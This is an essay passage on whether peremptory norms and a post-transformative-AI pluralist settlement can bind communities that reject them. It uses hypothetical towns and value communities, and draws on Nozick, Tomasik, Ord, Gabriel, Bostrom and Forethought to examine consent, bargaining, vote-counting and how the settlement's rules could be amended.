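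Nozick used this argument to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Simmons explains that the association's special standing depends on how many people have consented to its services. An association that imposed itself by force would have no better claim to punish wrongdoers than a group of its own subjects.

Northam is an independent. Suppose its constables cross the river to seize a man they accuse of stealing cattle. If the nine towns have good reason to distrust Northam's trials, they may turn the constables back, but they owe Northam some other way to pursue the thief. If the constables come to recapture an escaped slave, the nine towns owe Northam nothing for stopping them, because Nozick's compensation is for people barred from doing something that might have turned out harmless, and enslaving a person always violates her rights.

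Nozick's account is less satisfactory on who may define slavery. In his theory, the dominant association has no special right to decide which methods are reliable. It acts on its own judgment, as anyone may, and gets its way because it is the strongest. If Northam had the largest guard in the valley, it would be turning back other towns' constables. But the demand for compensation is useful even to those who reject the rest of the theory. A group that makes an outsider give up its own courts should at least give the outsider fair access to the common court.

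### Three disputes that lawyers often combine

The history of the slave trade shows why Northam's three possible objections need separate answers. France agreed that the trade was wrong but would not let the British navy search its ships, so it accepted the duty while disputing who could enforce it.

Northam could likewise admit that slavery is wrong but tell the other towns to mind their own business. This objection is weak because the slaves are entitled to defend themselves and to ask others for help. It becomes stronger if the nine towns choose a method that would kill hundreds of people, including many slaves. The towns could start by protecting everyone who escapes and refusing to buy goods made by slaves. Whether any of these measures is acceptable depends on what it would do to people, not on Northam's refusal.

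Disputes about definition are harder. The court might rule that a seven-year debt is slavery, then that a two-year debt is, and then that an apprenticeship is if the apprentice can leave only by paying a fee. Northam's duty not to enslave people does not determine how far the court should extend the definition. Argentina raised a similar problem in 2022 when it argued that a state's view of the scope of a peremptory norm should have legal effects.

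Northam would rename its slaves debtors if it alone could decide what counts as slavery, and the other nine towns could use an unlimited power to decide to take control of Northam's whole economy. A court with judges from all ten towns would be better, as would requiring nearly all the towns to agree before the definition expands. Northam would have little reason to complain if it lost under such a procedure. Its refusal of the original rule should not invalidate a fair procedure, but its arguments about debt and apprenticeship should be heard.

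### Whether a state's consent matters

Simmons defends consent because individuals are naturally free. States are organisations that rule individuals, so their consent needs a different defence. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan argued that state consent cannot make international law legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people. When a dictator signs a treaty, the people living under that dictator have not agreed to it. Buchanan and Robert Keohane later gave the continuing consent of democratic states a role in judging international institutions, which largely avoids this problem.

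Thomas Christiano gives state consent a larger role but also limits it. He thinks that without a fair world parliament, agreements among states that represent their people are a reasonable way to make common rules. But he also thinks states have a duty to cooperate on morally urgent problems such as dangerous climate change, so a state may refuse only if it has a reasonable objection to what the others propose.

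Matthew Lister (2011) defends actual consent as a source of legitimacy for much of international law, because cooperation between states differs from cooperation within them. About two hundred governments can negotiate a treaty and decide whether to sign it, but nobody can ask each of millions of citizens to agree to every law. Lister does not think consent is necessary to justify enforcing peremptory norms, however, at least if they are "narrowly understood". This exception fits the ban on slavery well, but gives less support to a court that keeps expanding the definition of a peremptory norm.

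Samantha Besson's *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016) argues that state consent to international law is valuable because states reasonably disagree about so much of that law. *Law Beyond the State*, Besson's reply to the philosopher Liam Murphy, argues that consent works as an exception, justified on democratic grounds, to authority that international law would otherwise have, and is not what makes that law valid or legitimate.

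This is close to the persistent objector rule, and it suggests where the exemption should stop. If the exemption exists because peoples who govern themselves can reasonably disagree, it does not cover a government that wants to keep slaves, since that disagreement is not reasonable and the slaves have no say in it.

Other writers question whether a power to refuse protects states at all. Pavel (2026), in *A Ética do Consentimento Estatal ao Direito Internacional*, argues that unrestricted state consent can undermine sovereignty. The ban on aggression illustrates this, because a state that could refuse it would be freer to act but would make its neighbours' independence less secure.

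Suppose Northam has 900 residents, of whom 300 are slaves who cannot vote. When its council refuses the ban on slavery, it can speak for at most 600 people, and for none of the people the ban would free. Now suppose Northam frees the slaves, gives them the vote, and then decides by a large majority to allow two-year debt contracts that the common court wants to forbid. That refusal deserves much more respect, though the nine towns would still have reason to ask how the debtors voted.

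## Whether a settlement after transformative AI could bind communities that rejected its floor

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did or more, could make people enormously rich and open up resources far beyond Earth. People with different values would want to use those resources differently, so they might agree on a *pluralist settlement*, which divides resources and authority so that each group can live by its own values. A group that runs its share by its own values is a *value community*. The *floor* is the set of minimum rules that every community must keep, whatever its values. A ban on torture is an obvious candidate for the floor.

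Nobody has negotiated such a settlement. Several writers have proposed parts of one, mostly to show how much people with different values could gain by cooperating, but they say little about what to do with a group that refuses.

### Deals among people who disagree

One proposal is to let people with different moral views trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat, and both think the deal makes the world better.

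A free trade has to leave each party better off, by its own standards, than it would be without a deal. A party that would do worse will refuse, so trade alone cannot produce a floor that binds a dissenter. Ord does not discuss imposing rules on people who turn an offer down. Victoria and Paul can each end their arrangement at any time, and if Paul does, the animals lose their protection without having been consulted.

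In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, where the winner could impose its values on everyone. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth nothing, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They might instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. Each side could then get about 60 for certain.

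Tomasik accepts that power decides how much each group gets from such a bargain, because no group will settle for less than it could expect from fighting. His example is "Farmer Joe", who thinks Black Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. A compromise with Joe would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because his opponents are so much stronger. They might also offer him a couple of shirts in exchange for letting them change his mind.

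Tomasik is describing how bargaining works, not claiming that the results are fair. But his example shows why a bargain is a poor basis for a floor. If Joe's side had half the power, the same method would presumably allow a lot of slavery, and the enslaved would count only to the extent that they or their allies had power.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is fairly optimistic about trade. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. The essay does not address whether a settlement may bind a group that rejected its rules, but it warns that a majority could ban things a minority values highly,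 and that the outcome of any bargain depends on what would happen without one. In January 2026 Forethought published essays on world government and on a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

### Common ground, exit and inherited rules

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) comes closer to the idea of a floor. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which principles should govern AI when people disagree about morality. He looks for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are a good candidate. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare.

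Gabriel adds that designers may have to build limits into AI to prevent oppressive or harmful practices, even where a society widely supports them. Such a society would not have agreed to the limits. But Gabriel is discussing the design of a technology and does not say what authority outsiders would have over a society that rejected the limits. In practice, limits on the technology might have much the same effect as authority over the society. If every capable AI refused to help torture anyone, a community that relied on AI for its police and prisons would have a floor whether or not it had agreed to one.

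Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia" in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People would found, join and leave communities as they liked, and a community could be as strict as its members wanted. A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other and would enforce each person's right to leave. Since rights belong to individuals in Nozick's theory, a community presumably could not cancel the right to leave by objecting to it. The floor contains very little else, and Nozick thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery.

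In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers the question from a newcomer's position. He thinks much more powerful beings probably exist, such as advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. This "cosmic host" may have norms, and Bostrom argues that humans would have reason to build superintelligence that respects them, even though humans had no part in making them. Members of the cosmic order might be free to use some resources for their own purposes within limits the order sets, an arrangement much like a settlement with a floor.

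Bostrom does not treat consent as a condition of being bound. A guest has reason to follow the rules of the house, and an immigrant may have reason to obey even mildly harmful laws that other people made. But guests and immigrants usually choose to come, while a community may find itself inside a settlement without choosing to join. Bostrom also suggests deferring to the cosmic host because it probably knows far more than humans do. That reason would not support deferring to a majority of value communities if the dissenting community had equally good AI advisers.

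### Ten communities and a ban on torture

Suppose ten value communities are dividing 1,000 star systems, and each is due to receive 100. Nine want the floor to ban torture. The tenth, Calder, believes that justice requires wrongdoers to suffer, and has said so at every session of the talks. None of the writers above discusses a case like this, but their arguments help predict what would happen under three possible rules.

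If the floor requires unanimity, Calder can demand star systems in exchange for its vote. Suppose each of the other nine communities would give up as many as 5 star systems to get the ban on torture. Calder can then ask for up to 45, nearly one and a half times its own share. A community with a single member could ask for just as much, because this bargaining power doesn't depend on size. If Calder asks for too much, there is no ban, and people in all ten communities go without protection. The nine can still refrain from torture, but nothing would stop one of them from taking it up later.

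Requiring unanimity also rewards insincere objections. Ord worried that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. Once Calder has its 45 star systems, the other communities will wish they had objected too. If five had objected, the remaining five could have offered them 5 systems each, and for an objector, gaining 5 is still much better than giving up 5. The supporters would have trouble telling which objections were real because, as Ord points out, it is hard to know what anyone would have done without a deal.

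**A floor with an exemption for early objectors** follows the persistent objector rule. The ban binds the nine but not Calder, so Calder's objection can no longer deprive people elsewhere of protection, and Calder loses much of its bargaining power. People inside Calder remain unprotected, including anyone it creates later and, unless the floor forbids sending people there, anyone other communities send.

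Calder could still demand payment for giving up its exemption, and could demand more by planning more torture. Forethought describes this kind of extortion with an example in which Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat lots of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. On moral views that give suffering extra weight, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Forethought concludes that it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. This is a good reason not to give Calder an exemption it could use as a threat.

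An exemption also encourages cautious communities to object to every proposed rule, since the freedom they preserve might be useful later. In international law, an objector has to repeat its objection for years and put up with other governments' disapproval, but objecting is very easy in a negotiation that lasts a few weeks. The settlement could discourage this by charging objectors a fee, but it would then be selling permission to torture.

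**A floor without exemption.** The ban binds Calder despite its objection, and the nine communities gain the bargaining power that Calder loses. People in Calder are protected from torture, at least on paper. But communities with harmless, unpopular practices are at risk, because nine communities that can impose a ban on torture could also impose one on a religion. Since objecting no longer exempts Calder, Calder has reason to look for allies who will help it block the rule, to argue about what counts as torture, or to refuse to join at all.

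Refusing to join is a serious possibility. Suppose Calder would have a 10 percent chance of winning all 1,000 star systems in a war, and it values star systems in strict proportion to their number. Fighting is then worth 100 systems to Calder, before counting the damage from the war. If the ban takes away a quarter of the value of everything Calder owns, its 100 systems under the settlement are worth only 75, and it will fight. The nine would have to offer it about 134 systems to prevent a war.

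The result changes if Calder mainly wants a secure home and has little use for its hundredth star system. A guaranteed share is then worth far more to it than a one-in-ten chance of everything, and it would probably accept the ban without extra compensation. Tomasik thinks few groups would rather gamble. One example is a group that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would prefer an even chance of all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half, because half the matter would give it only a quarter of the value.

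### A floor without a history

The International Law Commission's test for a peremptory norm usually starts with custom, which takes years of practice to form. Those years show whether states mean what they say and give dissenters time to notice a new rule and object. AI delegates might draft a floor in a few days. At first, that floor would be more like a treaty that Calder refused to join than a custom, so the usual legal explanation of how a rule can bind states without their individual consent would not yet apply.

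The nine can answer that the ban on torture already binds every state, and that Calder's founders presumably lived in one. They could not have escaped the ban by declaring independence, since existing custom binds new states too. This is a good answer for torture, slavery and genocide, but it is less complete if Calder grew out of a company or a religious movement with members in many countries, because the ban in its present form mainly concerns states. The answer fails for rules with no precedent, such as a limit on what kinds of minds a community may create, so the nine can rely on existing law only if they keep their floor close to it.

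### Communities that multiply

There are about 200 states, and no government can create twenty allies overnight, but a community of *digital minds*, which run on computers, might be able to. Suppose each of the ten communities starts with 10 million members. Calder then founds 20 daughter communities that share its values, and copies its members until it and its daughters together have 410 million. The other nine stay the same size, and nobody's territory changes.

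| How the settlement counts votes | For the ban | Against the ban | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per community | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| One vote per member | 90 million | 410 million | 18% |
| One vote per star system | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| One vote per founding community | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Bostrom lists several such methods for a cosmic order, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He argues that humans should not insist on the method they happen to find fairest. That may be good advice for newcomers to an existing order, but the people who write a settlement have to choose a method.

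Counting star systems gives Calder no reason to copy itself, but it lets the rich outvote everyone else. Counting only founding communities also prevents Calder from manufacturing a majority, but communities founded later would never get a vote. They would be worse off than new states, which are bound by existing custom but can help make new law.

The International Law Commission's requirement of a "very large and representative majority" works rather well here. The word "representative" seemed vague when applied to states, but it prevents an obvious form of cheating among communities that can copy themselves. Twenty daughter communities with Calder's values would add a lot to the headcount but very little to the range of traditions. Nine communities that had all copied their values from one founder would be unrepresentative for the same reason. Somebody would still have to decide how much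 a copy must change before it counts as a separate tradition. That question could come up often, since Forethought expects that some people may upload themselves to computers and then modify themselves in many different ways.

### Members who cannot leave

Nozick introduced his framework for utopia with a thought experiment in which people imagine worlds to live in. Any rational creature they imagine may leave for a world of its own choosing. Nozick used the term "east-berlin" for a world that some inhabitants could not leave.

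A value community could build members who never want to leave, so it might not need a wall. Forethought warns that people could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. A right to leave is therefore not enough protection for beings whose wishes the community has designed. Designing their wishes also strengthens the argument that a government cannot refuse protection on its victims' behalf, because Calder has very little claim to speak for people if it wrote their agreement.

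Designed minds also make torture harder to define. Calder might create a mind that wants to be hurt, or a simple program that may or may not feel pain. Tomasik imagines a dispute over a company's method of training robots, which works extremely well but makes them suffer. The eventual compromise lets the company use the method only if it shows an ethics committee that it really needs to. That seems reasonable for a practice with large benefits, but a ban on torture that allowed it in cases of need would be a weak floor.

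The nine could instead forbid anyone from creating a mind in order to make it suffer severely, whatever the mind says it wants. This would stop the worst things Calder might do. But it goes further than the existing ban on torture, so the nine would have to defend it as a new rule.

### Stronger enforcement and permanent mistakes

International law is weakly enforced, and governments often torture people in secret. A settlement after transformative AI might be enforced much better. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts practically unbreakable. That would greatly help Calder's prisoners, who need a ban on torture that is actually enforced.

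However, strict enforcement also makes it harder to correct a bad rule. States changed the old custom on foreign governments' immunity partly by departing from it. If a rule can't be broken, nobody can show in this way that the world is better without it. Bostrom warns that AI could also enforce a single view of the world by censoring dissent automatically and using lie detectors to discourage forbidden thoughts. Permanent global control of that kind may never have been feasible before.

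A floor written in 1900 would probably not have prohibited colonial rule, and many governments would gladly have added a ban on homosexuality. Today's governments could make equally serious mistakes. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it kept animals in conditions that may well be a moral catastrophe. Few governments would now include a ban on factory farming in a floor.

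Distance could weaken enforcement. Tomasik asks what would stop a group in a remote galaxy from destroying other groups' inspectors, and suggests mixing the groups so that each galaxy contains enough of every faction to monitor the others and enforce the rules. That might protect Calder's prisoners, but Calder would no longer have a region to itself, and the settlement would lose part of what made it pluralist.

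### The objector's case

Calder can argue that the floor is only the majority's values backed by force. On this view, the nine communities took beliefs they happen to share, called them minimum standards, and built machines to impose them. If they had agreed with Calder, they might have made painful punishment compulsory.

Forethought's essay gives Calder some support. It argues that people agree about morality today partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after walking 10 metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after hard pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If the nine force Calder to stop torturing people, Calder's grandchildren will probably be grateful, but their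 gratitude alone would not show that the nine were right.

Majorities also ban things that do little harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelics, which most rich countries have criminalised. To someone who thinks only pleasure matters, these countries have arguably banned the best goods that money can buy.

This is a good argument against giving nine communities a general power over the tenth, but a much weaker one against a ban on torture. Calder asks the others not to force their values on it, but it forces its own on its prisoners, who have far more to lose. The nine cannot stay neutral by leaving Calder alone, because that would let Calder decide who may use force on whom. The nine still have to limit their own power, and they could do so in several ways.

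A settlement could limit its floor to grave harm to people who have not freely accepted it, which would leave out psychedelic drugs and marriages among consenting adults. Gabriel's discussion of human rights supports this approach. People in many cultures accept duties not to harm others, but they agree less on duties to provide things such as health care. However, such a narrow floor would let a community leave its members poor and ignorant.

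The nine could also make sure the floor has broad support. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. Companies had written more of them than any other kind of organisation had, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Many of the documents used the same words, such as "fairness", with different meanings. Ten communities founded by engineers from two countries would have the same problem. It would help to hear from people Calder has punished, since its delegates are unlikely to describe the punishments fairly. Broad support would make the ban less likely to be a local prejudice, though it would not turn Calder's refusal into consent.

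On Nozick's account, the nine would owe Calder no compensation for giving up torture, because torture clearly violates rights. They might owe it some for intrusive inspections, or for harmless rituals banned under a broad definition.

They might also offer compensation just to avoid a war. In the earlier example, each of the nine would give up fewer than 4 star systems to provide the 34 extra, which is less than they were willing to give up under unanimity. To discourage communities from inventing objections, the nine could compensate them only for practices they had before the talks began. This would serve some of the same purpose as requiring a persistent objector to object early and keep objecting, because a long record is harder to fake than a sudden conviction.

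### Revising the floor

Under Article 53, a later peremptory norm can change an existing one, but the article sets up no procedure for making the new norm, so states would have to change their practice and beliefs over time. A settlement with strict enforcement cannot rely on such gradual change, so it needs an amendment procedure from the start.

If the nine wrongly ban a harmless practice, Calder loses it until they correct the rule, whereas if they wrongly let Calder torture people, no later vote can undo what happened to the victims. This is a good reason to bind Calder now, but it depends on the chance of correcting the rule later, so the procedure matters. Some bans, however, do permanent damage even if the communities repeal them. A community that may not teach its religion for two centuries may have nobody left who wants to practise it.

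The voting threshold involves a similar choice. Suppose the founding communities can add a rule only if nine of the ten agree. Any two can then block an addition, which protects small minorities, though not a community that stands alone. Requiring nine votes for repeal as well would let two communities keep a mistaken rule in force forever, while requiring only six would let Calder make torture legal again by persuading five others.

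One solution would be to treat rules differently according to the harm they prevent. The bans on torture, slavery and genocide could need nine votes to repeal, while every other rule would expire after 50 years unless the communities renewed it. Gabriel thinks a real consensus has to be stable, meaning people still endorse its principles after seeing them in practice. A renewal vote would be a reasonable test of this, but only if members could hear the arguments against a rule and vote freely. The kind of censorship Bostrom describes would prevent that. A challenger should also be able to dispute a definition in court without having to hurt anyone first.

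Communities would have to agree on all this before they spread out. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up space is before the first probes leave, and the same is probably true of deciding how to amend the rules. He imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. If a community at the edge asked the congress to correct a mistake in the floor, it would have to live with the mistake for 110 million years while its request and the reply each travelled for 55 million years. Within the Milky Way, a round of decisions would take about 100,000 years.
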